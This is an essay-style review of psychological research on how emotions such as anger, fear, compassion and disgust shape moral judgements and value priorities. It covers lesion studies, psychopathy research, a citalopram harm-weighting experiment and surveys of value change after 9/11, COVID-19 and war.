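Anger has clearer effects on blame and punishment. In a 1998 experiment by Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock, some participants watched a clip of a bully beating up a teenager, and others watched a neutral clip. They then read about unrelated people whose carelessness had injured someone. The angry participants wanted harsher punishment than the neutral group did. Anger had less influence on participants who expected to have to justify their answers, although they felt just as angry.

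The appraisal-tendency framework predicts this carry-over because anger makes people more inclined to blame someone. In *Emotions as Moral Amplifiers*, Horberg, Oveis and Keltner (2011) extend the framework to morality in general and argue that each emotion strengthens the moral judgements that match its main appraisals. But anger may only have made the careless people look more to blame, so the harsher punishments are not evidence that justice had gained priority.

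The results of a 1999 follow-up by the same three researchers are harder to explain by appraisal alone. Participants watched a crime and learned either that the offender had been punished or that he had escaped punishment. The two groups were about equally angry, yet anger went with harsher punishment of unrelated people only when the original offender had gone free. If anger simply made everyone look more blameworthy, the offender's fate should not have mattered. Seeing injustice go uncorrected may make punishment a more urgent goal until someone is punished, which would be a temporary change in its weight. However, a story in which a criminal escapes also suggests that the courts are too lenient, and this could be a reason for severity even in someone who is calm.

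Lerner and three colleagues studied fear and anger soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They asked people to concentrate on what made them afraid or angry about the attacks, and showed them news chosen to arouse the same feeling. Fear increased people's estimates of the risks from terrorism and their plans to take precautions, while anger reduced both. Anger also went with support for more punitive policies, and fear with support for more conciliatory ones.

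Frightened people's higher risk estimates could explain their extra precautions even if they valued security no more than before. The emotions were also about the same subject as the judgements, and the groups saw different news, so the information itself may have caused some of the effect that the researchers attributed to emotion.

The link between fear and caution has held up better than most findings about emotion and morality. A 2020 meta-analysis by Sean Wake, Jolie Wormwood and Ajay Satpute found that fear, on average, made people see more risk and take fewer risks. This supports Lerner's work on risk, but the meta-analysis did not test whether fear changes how people rank security against other values.

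### Compassion against fairness

Research on empathy provides the clearest case of an emotion putting one moral value above another. In 1995 Daniel Batson and three colleagues reported two experiments in which helping a particular person meant treating others unfairly. In one, participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for help from a charity. The researchers told half of them to stay objective and the other half to imagine how she felt. All could then ask the charity to move her up the list, ahead of children who needed help more or had waited longer.

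About a third of those who stayed objective asked for her to be moved, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who imagined her feelings. Each group had only about 30 people, so the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 17 to 63 percentage points, but even 17 points would be substantial.

In the other experiment, participants decided which of two students would get a pleasant task and which an unpleasant one. Those who felt empathy for one student were more likely to favour that student. Like the other participants, they still judged favouritism less fair and less moral than impartial treatment, so empathy probably did not work by making the unfair choice look fair. Those who showed favouritism saw the conflict and chose against their own moral judgement, as they would if compassion had led them to give one person's welfare more weight.

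The experiment still does not perfectly demonstrate a change of weight. Someone who imagines Sheri's fear and pain may conclude that treatment would help her more than they had thought, which would be a change of appraisal. An experimenter could check this by asking participants how much treatment would help her before revealing that anyone would have to make a choice. The participants also felt compassion only for Sheri. If they had come to value kindness more in general, they should also have cared more about the other sick children, whose places they gave away. A value questionnaire such as Schwartz's would probably miss this sort of change, because it measures how much people care about others in general, not about one girl.

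A 2020 meta-analysis by William McAuliffe and colleagues of experiments that gave people instructions of this kind changes the interpretation of the gap. Compared with giving no instructions, telling people to stay objective reduced their empathic concern, but telling them to imagine another person's feelings did not significantly raise it. Batson's team did not include a group without instructions in the Sheri experiment, so it is possible that most people feel compassion for a sick child without prompting, and that staying objective made participants fairer than usual. Compassion would still have caused the gap, but favouritism would be the normal response.

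Other researchers have found similar conflicts, though without exactly repeating Batson's experiments. Steven Blader and Naomi Rothman reported in 2014 that empathy led people to give preferential treatment, but less so when they had to account for their decisions. In 2011 Paul Condon and David DeSteno found that people punished a cheat less severely after feeling compassion for someone else. The cheat had done nothing to earn sympathy, so in this case the compassion did spread beyond the person who aroused it.

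The nurse could face Batson's conflict on the ward. Suppose her friend's mother is third on the list for a hospice bed, and the nurse moves her to the top while admitting that this is unfair to the two families ahead of her. A false belief about fairness cannot explain what the nurse did. Her compassion made her friend's family count for more, at least while she changed the list.

### Regulating an emotion

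If an emotion affects a moral judgement, reducing the emotion should reduce the effect. The most studied method is reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation differently in order to feel less. For example, a participant might look at an upsetting scene as a doctor would.

In 2012 Matthew Feinberg and colleagues asked some participants to reappraise their reactions to an emotional film while others just watched it. Those who had practised reappraisal then reported weaker emotional reactions to stories about disgusting but harmless acts, and people with weaker reactions condemned the acts less often. In 2015 Raluca Szekely and Andrei Miu reported a similar pattern in sacrificial dilemmas, where people who habitually used reappraisal were more likely to accept harming one person to save others. Their lower emotional arousal statistically accounted for part of the difference. Conversely,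 people who have trouble managing their emotions tend to give more rule-based answers, according to *Why People with More Emotion Regulation Difficulties Made a More Deontological Judgment*.

Only Feinberg's experiment randomly assigned people to reappraise. The other two results are correlations, and people who often reappraise may differ from others in many ways, including how much they enjoy thinking problems through.

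Feelings may explain little of the variation in people's answers. *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?* measured people's emotions before and after they read a dilemma. In an experiment with 261 participants, dilemmas made people feel more guilty and hostile and less cheerful, whether or not they involved harming someone at close quarters. But the strength of these reactions was only weakly related to people's judgements. If that is typical, calming people down should change their judgements only slightly.

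Reappraisal is also poorly suited to testing whether emotions change priorities, because it works by changing how a person interprets a situation. Suppose the nurse tells herself that her friend would rather know the truth than wonder about it for years. She may feel less torn and decide to be honest. But she has also changed her estimate of how much the truth would hurt, which could lead to the same decision even if her compassion were as strong as before. To isolate the feeling, a researcher would need to reduce it without changing her view of her friend's situation.

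## Brain damage, psychopathy and drugs

Brain damage and drugs, unlike reappraisal, can alter emotional responses without requiring people to see the case differently. In principle, this makes it easier to isolate what a feeling contributes, but both affect much more than feelings.

In 2001 Joshua Greene and four colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged dilemmas. The researchers called a dilemma "personal" when someone would have to inflict serious harm directly, as in pushing the stranger off the footbridge, and "impersonal" when the harm was less direct, as in throwing the switch. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain regions that earlier research had linked to emotion, but this activity could have caused the judgements or resulted from them. Patients who have lost some of their emotional responses can help show which, because they should answer as other people do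 if emotion only follows a moral judgement.

### Six patients and fifty scenarios

Most of these patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. *How does morality work in the brain?* lists several imaging studies in which it was active during moral judgement. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, describe a man known as EVR, who lost part of this region at the age of 35, when surgeons removed a tumour. He still did well on tests of intelligence, language and attention, but he became too unreliable to keep his job, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, and ended up living with his parents.

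In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain. Interviews and relatives' reports indicated that five of them had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and that the sixth had milder deficits. All six had abnormal skin conductance responses to emotional pictures. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose damage lay elsewhere. Everyone read 50 scenarios and answered a question of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?"

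| Type of scenario | Number | Patients' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | Similar to both comparison groups |
| Impersonal moral | 11 | Similar to both comparison groups |
| Personal, with an obvious answer (abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it) | 8 | All patients refused, like almost everyone else |
| Personal, with a real conflict (smothering a baby to save a number of people) | 13 | Accepted the harm more often than both comparison groups |

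In the last group of scenarios, the odds that a patient would accept the harm were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. If a healthy person accepted such harms 40% of the time, a patient would accept them about 76% of the time. The patients accepted the harm more often than healthy people in all 13 scenarios. With only six patients, the size of the difference is very uncertain, and it was only just statistically significant.

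The patients' normal answers suggest that they weren't simply readier to act or to agree. "Yes" always meant carrying out the act, so such patients should sometimes have said yes to abandoning the baby. Healthy raters found the two kinds of personal scenario about equally emotional, so strong feeling doesn't seem necessary for refusing a harm that nothing justifies. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the usual moral rules and relied on them. No rule recommends abandoning a baby for convenience. When a rule against harming people conflicts with a rule about saving as many as possible, healthy people have a feeling that helps them choose between the rules, and the patients may lack it.

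The experiment cannot show whether the patients gave less weight to avoiding harm or found smothering the baby less terrible. Participants also had to say what they would do, so the patients may have thought the harm was as wrong as anyone else did.

Other researchers have repeated the main finding. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two further studies in which patients with vmPFC damage were more willing to harm one person to benefit several. It also describes an experiment by Giovanna Moretto and colleagues that measured skin conductance during the dilemmas. Healthy people with stronger responses were less likely to accept the harm, while the patients accepted it without producing such a response beforehand. This is more direct evidence for an emotional explanation than the patients' choices alone.

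### Why the same patients refuse unfair offers

In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) found that patients with vmPFC damage refused unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than the comparison groups did. These were offers in which another player proposed to keep $7, $8 or $9 out of $10. Anger is the usual explanation for refusing such offers, so if the damage simply removed emotion, the patients would be expected to accept more of them than other people do.

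Koenigs and colleagues try to reconcile the two results by distinguishing between emotions. The damage reduces feelings of concern for others, such as compassion and guilt, but leaves people short-tempered when provoked. A dilemma about strangers calls on concern, and an insulting offer provokes anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* expresses more doubt that altered emotion can explain both results in any simple way. It also notes that the players won or lost real money, while the dilemmas were imaginary.

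Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino (2009), in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, tested a different explanation. In the usual game, the offer is a number on a screen and the money comes later. The patients may not have found such an abstract sum very attractive, which would give them less reason to put up with the unfairness. The researchers asked seven patients, six people with damage outside the frontal lobes and 14 healthy people to respond to offers of a share of €10. In one version, the offer appeared only on the screen. In another, participants also received an envelope containing the cash, which they could open if they accepted.

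The patients refused unfair splits more often than the other participants when the offer appeared on a screen, as in the earlier study, but accepted as many as healthy people when the cash was in front of them. The offers were equally unfair in both versions, so a short temper alone cannot explain the change. The patients also treated unfair offers from a person and from a computer alike, while the comparison participants did not. Anger may still have contributed, since visible cash could be attractive enough to outweigh it.

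According to Moretti and colleagues, brain damage had made distant money less important to these patients. The version without the envelope isn't enough to establish this, because patients who weigh fairness against money could also refuse if fairness had become more important to them.

*Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients with Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex* tried to estimate such weights by fitting an economic model to the choices of six patients. The model uses one number for guilt, defined as how much a player dislikes having more than the other person, and one for envy, defined as how much she dislikes having less. The number for guilt was unusually low in the patients. This fits their answers to the dilemmas better than a general loss of emotion does, although the model infers guilt from choices and does not measure what anyone felt.

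### What else the damage affects

Schneider and Koenigs describe many other effects of vmPFC damage that could alter moral choices. Patients often choose inconsistently, preferring one item to a second and the second to a third, but the third to the first. They keep choosing a food after they have eaten their fill of it. They have trouble imagining future events, and rewards lose their appeal for them unusually fast as the delay grows. If a patient cannot keep track of how much she likes ordinary things, her answers to a moral dilemma may reflect a general problem with valuing options. In *Economic and social values in the brain*, Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) consider it unsettled whether the vmPFC uses the same mechanism for social and economic value.

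According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients also take less account of intentions and base their moral judgements mainly on outcomes, so they judge abnormally when someone tries to cause harm and fails, or causes it by accident. The review suggests that they struggle to consider anything beyond what is in front of them, including other people's minds and the future effects of their own actions. On this view, a patient might accept smothering the baby because she does not vividly imagine doing it.

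A study of a different brain region, the hippocampus, which is essential for memory and for picturing scenes, makes poor imagination a less likely explanation. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with hippocampal damage accepted sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did. If difficulty imagining the act made people accept it, these patients should have accepted it more often. Their skin conductance also showed greater arousal during the task. This fits the idea that emotional arousal pushes people away from causing harm, though the patients could also have been aroused because they found the decision unusually difficult.

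It is uncertain whether patients with vmPFC damage feel less in general. Schneider and Koenigs cite one study in which patients reported weaker negative emotions than before the damage, and another in which patients responded normally when experimenters induced different moods. Studies of regret after a lost gamble have also produced conflicting results, perhaps because the damage in some patients extended into a neighbouring region. Antoine Bechara and Antonio Damasio have proposed that the vmPFC matters for emotions about events a person expects, but not about events that have just happened. If they are right, a patient could feel little dread before pushing the stranger, when dread would affect her choice, yet be horrified afterwards.

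### Psychopathy and alexithymia

Psychopathy offers another test, because psychopathic people lack empathy and remorse without having a brain injury. They often lie, manipulate others and break the law. If emotion were necessary for moral judgement, they should have trouble telling right from wrong.

The evidence that psychopaths judge moral dilemmas differently from other people is weak. In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser found that psychopathic offenders answered moral dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists three more studies in which psychopathy made no difference to people's decisions, and three in which it was associated with a greater willingness to sacrifice one person to save many. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that a 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall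 and colleagues found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements.

Psychopathy combines several traits, including callousness and impulsive antisocial behaviour, so a small average effect can hide larger differences between them. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that different components predict opposite moral decisions. The question researchers ask also matters. As the title of *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* indicates, people with more of these traits differed from others in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable. Earlier studies did not all ask the same question, which could explain part of their disagreement.

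A psychopathic offender may also know which answer other people expect. Gawronski and Ng describe an experiment in which some American online workers judged whether they personally found the acts in a set of dilemmas acceptable, and others judged whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others partly in their own standards and partly in their understanding of society's. The difference in understanding counts against the popular idea that psychopaths know the rules perfectly well but don't care.

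Still, the weak link with judgement is hard to reconcile with a theory in which every moral verdict requires an emotion. It is more compatible with emotion affecting whether people act on their verdicts. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* found that people with stronger psychopathic traits were less inclined to avoid guilt and less trustworthy in decisions involving another person. However, neither that study nor the dilemma studies changed anyone's emotions, and people high in psychopathy differ from others in many ways besides how much they feel.

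Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, varies across the general population and often goes with lower empathy. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* found that people with more alexithymia were more likely to approve of personally harming one person to save several. Lower concern for the victim statistically accounted for the link. The phrase "leads to" in the title overstates the evidence, because the researchers measured alexithymia and concern without manipulating either.

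People with alexithymia still have emotions but struggle to identify them. A nurse with the condition might feel her chest tighten when her grieving friend asks about the brother's death, yet be unable to say whether she feels pity or fear. She might find it easier to tell the truth if her feelings affected her answer only when she could recognise them, but alexithymia alone should make no difference if they affected it even when she couldn't. The link with lower concern suggests that people's reactions to the victim explain the result better than their ability to name those reactions, but the study did not test the two separately.

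### A serotonin drug and moral dilemmas

Drugs have an advantage over brain damage and personality traits because researchers can decide at random who takes them. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. NEJM Clinician describes the study as a double-blind crossover in which the same 24 volunteers took citalopram, a placebo and atomoxetine, a drug that acts on another messenger, noradrenaline. This design removes differences in personality by comparing each volunteer with themselves.

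After taking citalopram, volunteers were more likely to judge harmful acts forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also refused fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Both effects were larger in people with more empathy. Since a refusal also costs the other player money, the researchers concluded that the drug had made people more averse to harming others. Patients with vmPFC damage showed roughly the reverse pattern, accepting more harm in dilemmas and refusing more unfair offers.

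But serotonin affects how readily people act, as well as their aversions. According to *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, people are normally slower or less likely to act when they expect something unpleasant, and reducing serotonin removes this effect. Citalopram might therefore have made volunteers more reluctant to do anything with an unpleasant result, and the footbridge problem cannot be used to distinguish this reluctance from an aversion to harm.

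### Estimating a weight from money and pain

To separate these explanations and measure aversion to harm more precisely, Crockett's group replaced imaginary deaths with real electric shocks. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014), participants chose between options that paired different amounts of money for themselves with different numbers of painful shocks. The shocks would go either to the participant or to an anonymous stranger. Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger pain than to spare themselves, which the researchers call hyperaltruism.

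Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, then repeated the task with drugs. They first adjusted the current for each person, so that a shock was mildly painful but tolerable. Each participant made 172 choices, knowing that the computer would pick one and carry it out. The researchers described the choices with a model that, in its simplest form, gives the value of taking more money along with more shocks:

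value = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

κ (kappa) measures, from 0 to 1, how much pain counts relative to money. At 0, a person would deliver any number of shocks for a profit, and as κ approaches 1, she would pay more and more to prevent a single shock. Each participant had one κ for her own pain and another for the stranger's.

Suppose a participant can gain an extra £5 if a stranger receives ten extra shocks. When money is measured in pounds, two values of κ give opposite results.

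| | κ = 0.30 | κ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the extra money | 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.60 × 5 = 3.0 |
| Cost of the extra shocks | 0.30 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.40 × 10 = 4.0 |
| Value of accepting | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Price at which she would be indifferent | 43p per shock | 67p per shock |

The model turns the value of an offer into a probability of accepting it, so that people usually take offers with a high positive value, usually refuse those with a strongly negative one, and are unpredictable near zero. With a typical S-shaped curve, the participant in the example might accept 62% of the time when κ is 0.30 and 27% when it is 0.40. The full model predicted about 85% of people's choices.

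It also allows for people who dislike losses more than they like equal gains. The arrangement of the options let the researchers separate this, and a reluctance to act, from κ. One option was always the default, and participants had to press a key to switch. Switching brought more money and more shocks in half the trials, and less money and fewer shocks in the other half. A person who dislikes losses or dislikes acting tends to keep the default, so she delivers fewer shocks in the first kind of trial but more in the second. A person with a higher κ delivers fewer in both.

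### How the drugs moved the weight

In one experiment, 43 people took a single dose of citalopram and 46 took a placebo. Citalopram raised κ for both the stranger's pain and the participant's own. People on the placebo would give up an average of 44p to prevent a shock to the stranger and 35p to prevent one to themselves, compared with 73p and 60p for people on citalopram. Over the whole experiment, people on the drug chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves. Neither reluctance to act nor greater dislike of losses could explain the change.

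A second experiment tested levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, in 43 people, with 43 others on a placebo. Levodopa did not significantly change either κ, but it reduced the gap between them, so people no longer clearly put the stranger's pain above their own. They delivered about ten more shocks to the stranger over the experiment. This result is tentative because the change in the gap was only just significant and did not differ significantly from the effect of citalopram on the same gap.

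The citalopram study comes closer than any other experiment on emotion and moral choice to measuring a change of weight. It used real pain and real money, assigned the drug at random, and separated the weight from a tendency to do nothing. Crockett and colleagues also checked that neither drug altered the point at which people found shocks painful. But the study is poor evidence that *emotion* changed the weight. People on citalopram reported feeling slightly more feeble, troubled and incompetent, and none of these differences was significant once the researchers corrected for the number of feelings tested. People's moods also did not predict how much they would pay to prevent a shock. The drug may have changed a reaction too brief to show up on a questionnaire, or it may have changed the weight without any feeling at all.

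Another problem with κ is much like the one that centring creates in questionnaires. Because the weights on pain and money must add up to 1, pain cannot gain weight without money losing it. A person whose concern about pain had risen by two-thirds would choose in much the same way as one whose interest in money had fallen by two-fifths. A reduced interest in money would explain why citalopram increased κ by about the same amount for both recipients. It also fits the finding that people on the drug speeded up less when one option was much more valuable than the other, which the researchers interpret as greater caution. They could test this explanation by having participants trade money against something painless but tedious, such as waiting in an empty room. If citalopram also raised the price people put on waiting, it probably changed how much they valued money.

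Even if citalopram really made people give more weight to others' pain, the effect would not be specific to moral values, because the weight they gave their own pain rose as much. The difference between κ for others' pain and κ for their own is a better measure of moral concern, and the drug did not change it.

That difference also depends on the situation. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reproduced it online with imaginary shocks. People chose the less painful option in 46% of trials when a stranger would receive the shocks and in 37% when they would receive the shocks themselves. But *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* found that although people would give up money to spare others pain, they were reluctant to accept pain themselves so that others could benefit.

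*Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) found that the preference for sparing strangers almost disappeared when people chose between losses of money instead of gains. Oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in the brain, restored it. Participants who had taken oxytocin also saw the task more as one of harming somebody. This perception helped explain the link between their general attitudes to harming people and how they weighed the stranger's pain against their own. At least part of the apparent shift in weight may therefore be a change of appraisal, and estimating κ from choices alone would not separate the two.

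## Surveys of emotional dispositions and of values over time

Most experiments on emotion and morality last an hour or two and involve at most a few hundred people. Surveys can follow thousands of people for years, but they are weaker evidence about causes because researchers don't assign emotions to the respondents.

### Easily disgusted people

Some people feel disgust much more readily than others. Psychologists call this trait disgust sensitivity and measure it by asking people how disgusting they find things such as mouldy food. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results with a total sample of 72,443 and found that people who were more easily disgusted tended to judge wrongdoing more harshly (r = 0.23).

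A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's judgements. Someone who is more easily disgusted than average has about a 57% chance of also judging more harshly than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The link is modest, but it is larger than the effect of temporary disgust: it is equivalent to a d of about 0.47, while Landy and Goodwin put the effect of temporary disgust at 0.11 at most.

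Donner's team sorted the judgements using moral foundations theory, developed by Haidt and others, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). Disgust sensitivity predicted judgements about sanctity best. Sexual disgust was a better predictor than disgust at sources of infection, and the strongest link was between sexual disgust and sanctity. Some of that last link may come from overlapping questions, since a person who disapproves of casual sex will probably call it both disgusting and impure.

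Political ideology could also produce the correlation, if conservatives are both more easily disgusted and stricter about purity. Van Leeuwen, Dukes and colleagues tested this in *Disgust sensitivity relates to moral foundations independent of political ideology*, using several published and unpublished datasets, and found that the link did not depend on ideology.

A more serious objection is that easily disgusted people may rate everything as worse. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* supports this with four studies. People who were more sensitive to many other feelings also made harsher moral judgements, and easily disgusted people also gave more extreme ratings of non-moral things. Someone who calls mould revolting, a dull film unbearable and shoplifting appalling may just tend to use strong words. Researchers could correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating across moral and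 non-moral items from each of their ratings.

But a tendency to give extreme answers should make people as harsh about unfairness as about impurity, and Donner's team found a stronger link with sanctity. *So Gross and Yet so Far Away*, by van Dijke, van Houwelingen and colleagues, found that trait disgust was more closely tied to judgements of distant wrongs, such as a politician's corruption, than of near ones, such as a spouse's cheating. Trait anger and trait fear showed no such difference. Extreme answering does not easily explain this pattern either. It probably accounts for part of the 0.23, but not for the stronger link with sanctity.

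The survey result and the near-zero laboratory result can both be correct. The experiments tested only brief disgust from an unrelated source, whereas an easily disgusted person has also felt more disgust all her life at the acts she is judging. That disgust may have made her views about sex stricter, or she may have learned both the disgust and the disapproval from a strict upbringing. Neither explanation implies that a foul smell would make her judge shoplifting more harshly. The correlation therefore does not support the early experiments, and their failure does not settle whether disgust shapes people's views of purity over many years.

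### The emotions people have and the emotions they want

Other surveys compare people's value priorities with their emotions in daily life. Nelissen, Dijker and de Vries (2007), in *Emotions and goals*, asked people how important various values were to them and how often they felt particular emotions. Values correlated with emotions related to the same goals. One reason could be that values influence what people do. An ambitious person enters more competitions, so she has more occasions for pride even if winning pleases her no more than it pleases others.

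*Emotions and concerns* avoids some of this difficulty by looking at situations. In two of its studies people recalled past events, and in the third they reported on events during their daily lives. When a situation involved values such as ambition and success, people tended to feel more pride and anger. Appraisal theory predicts this, but the finding does not show that the pride or anger then made success more important to them.

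People's values are also related to the emotions they want to feel. *Desired emotions across cultures* (Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 2,328 people in eight samples from different regions of the world. Those who put self-transcendence first wanted to feel more empathy and compassion, and those who put self-enhancement first wanted more anger and pride. People who favoured openness to change wanted more interest and excitement, while those who favoured conservation wanted more calm and less fear. The desire for anger is the most surprising result, because anger is usually unpleasant, but a person who wants power may still find it useful.

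The pattern held regardless of what people felt, so these preferences did not simply reflect their existing emotions. A preliminary study with 200 people gave some evidence that values cause the preferences.

Surveys are harder to interpret if people seek out emotions that suit their values. A nurse may often feel compassion because she values kindness and so chooses to sit with grieving families, while a colleague avoids them. If compassion in turn strengthens kindness, the two nurses will differ more each year, and a survey at the end could not show how much they differed at the start.

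### Values after frightening events

Attacks, epidemics and wars frighten many people at once, and researchers have sometimes measured people's values beforehand. *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* compared matched groups of Finnish adolescents, 419 in all, from before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The group questioned the day after the attacks rated security higher than the earlier group, but the next two groups' ratings were closer to the earlier level. Adolescents questioned after the attacks also rated stimulation lower.

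In a larger American sample, changes lasted longer. *Character strengths before and after September 11* (2003) used an online questionnaire completed by 4,817 people. Scores for gratitude, hope, kindness, leadership, love, spirituality and teamwork were higher in the two months after the attacks than before, and remained elevated after ten months. But a person can describe herself as kinder without ranking kindness any higher among her values. Different kinds of people may also have sought out the questionnaire after the attacks.

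Both studies compared different people before and after, so neither could show whether the most frightened people changed the most. Following the same people is better, although their answers fluctuate even when nothing dramatic happens. According to *Early Adolescents' Value Development at War Time*, adults' scores for the same value, measured six weeks apart, have correlations between 0.62 and 0.82.

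Some researchers surveyed the same people before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ella Daniel, Anat Bardi and colleagues had been surveying more than 1,000 Australians since 2017, and described the results for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a Polish study that also began before the pandemic. The table compares these two studies with one from Italy and one from Senegal.

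| Country | When researchers measured values | Conservation values | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2017, 2018, 2019, the start of the pandemic, and eight to nine months later | Rose at once and stayed higher | Openness fell at first, then independence and intellectual pursuits gained importance; self-transcendence fell later |
| Poland | Nine months before the first lockdown, then two and four weeks into it | Security rose but the rise had faded by week four; obedience to rules stayed higher | Independent thought, humility and tolerance rose; hedonism fell |
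| Italy | Twice, 100 days apart, during the pandemic | No average change | No average change |
| Senegal | 2018 and 2022 | No significant change | Self-direction, hedonism, benevolence and universalism fell |

The changes whose size is clear were small. In *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland*, independent thought rose from 4.84 to 5.05, about 0.3 standard deviations, and hedonism fell from 4.21 to 4.04, about 0.2. The directions were also inconsistent. Independent thought and obedience to rules both became more important to Poles, although Schwartz's circle implies that openness should fall when conservation rises.

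*Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* acknowledges that its first questionnaire came after the outbreak, when people might already have changed, so it may have missed the most important period. Conservation did tend to gain importance among Italians who had lost income, compared with those whose finances had stayed the same, so economic trouble may affect values even when the average does not change. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* compares two surveys taken four years apart, so many other causes could have contributed.

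Only the Australian study links the changes to a feeling close to fear. The researchers asked people how worried they were about catching the virus. Those who worried more showed a larger rise in conservation values and a larger fall in self-transcendence. The Polish researchers also asked about concern for health, but they used the answers as a statistical control.

Worry may not have caused the changes in the Australians' values. They first answered the question about worry after the pandemic had begun, and a person who has come to care more about safety will worry more about a virus. Some people also had more reason to worry than others. Someone with a lung disease might have put security first because she was in more danger, even if she was calm. To isolate the effect of fear, researchers would have to ask people separately how frightened they were and how likely they thought they were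 to fall seriously ill. They could then compare people who saw the same risk but felt different amounts of fear.

*Value changes during war* (2025) measured perceived threat, which is an appraisal, not an emotion. The researchers surveyed 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 several weeks before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and again eight months later. On average, participants came to value societal security and power over others more, and achievement and freedom of action less. Those who felt more threatened themselves showed larger increases in the importance they gave to power and humility, and a larger decrease in concern for the welfare of all people. Those who saw more danger to people close to them showed a larger decrease in the importance of personal security and a smaller decrease in that of freedom of action. That the changes varied with who was in danger suggests that fear alone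 does not raise one fixed set of values.

Evidence on how long such changes last is mixed. The Finnish adolescents' scores seem to reflect a brief fright. The rise in security in Poland also faded quickly, even though the lockdown had lasted only four weeks, perhaps because people got used to the danger. In Australia, however, conservation values stayed higher for at least eight months, although the country had relatively few cases. Daniel and colleagues suggest that social distancing may have sustained the change. If so, changed circumstances explain it better than lasting fear does.

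### From a preference to a moral conviction

Emotion may also affect whether people treat something as a moral matter at all. Moralisation is the process by which something morally neutral for a person becomes a question of right and wrong. *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff et al., 2019) tracked this process in three studies of eating meat. The first involved students on a psychology course in Toronto whose lecturer often talked about animal suffering. In the other two, American adults took part in seven online sessions over about a month, in which questionnaires alternated with videos about the suffering of animals raised for food. The last study included only frequent meat-eaters who had said that eating meat was not at all immoral.

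Participants rated how much their view of eating meat reflected their core moral beliefs. They also rated the guilt, shame, disgust, anger, outrage and sadness they felt at the thought of eating it. Other questions measured "moral piggybacking", or connecting a new issue to a moral principle one already holds.

These emotions and moral piggybacking were the two best predictors of moralisation. In the last study, beliefs about animals' suffering and sympathy for the animals predicted nothing extra once the researchers controlled for these two. In seven of the eight comparisons across the three studies, people who felt these emotions more strongly at one questionnaire tended to moralise meat more at the next, even allowing for how much they had moralised it before. In the second study, each extra point on the five-point emotion scale went with a rise in moralisation of 0.31 to 0.49 points at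 the next questionnaire.

Most people did not change much. Only 57 of the 239 participants in the second study and 46 of the 350 in the third clearly came to see eating meat as a moral issue, and their scores rose steadily, by 0.3 to 0.4 points from one questionnaire to the next. More people moved slightly the other way, which Feinberg and colleagues interpret as resistance to pressure. But the average fall was only 0.05 points per questionnaire, and because the analysis grouped people by how their answers changed, random fluctuation could explain much of that fall.

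Feinberg and colleagues did not assign participants to feel more or less emotion, and everyone in the online studies saw the videos. Someone who had long cared about animals might feel guilty in the first week and reach a moral conclusion in the third without the guilt causing that conclusion. In the last study, people were more likely to moralise meat if they cared more about preventing harm or if being moral was central to who they were. The six emotions also rose and fell together so closely that the researchers averaged them, so the results cannot show whether guilt mattered more than disgust.

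An experiment by Daniel Wisneski and Linda Skitka, which Feinberg and colleagues describe, gives better evidence of causation. Disgusting images of abortion strengthened people's moral convictions about abortion, but disgusting images of other things did not. Disgust may therefore need to be about an issue to moralise it. But the images of abortion also gave people something to think about, so disgust may not have been the only cause.

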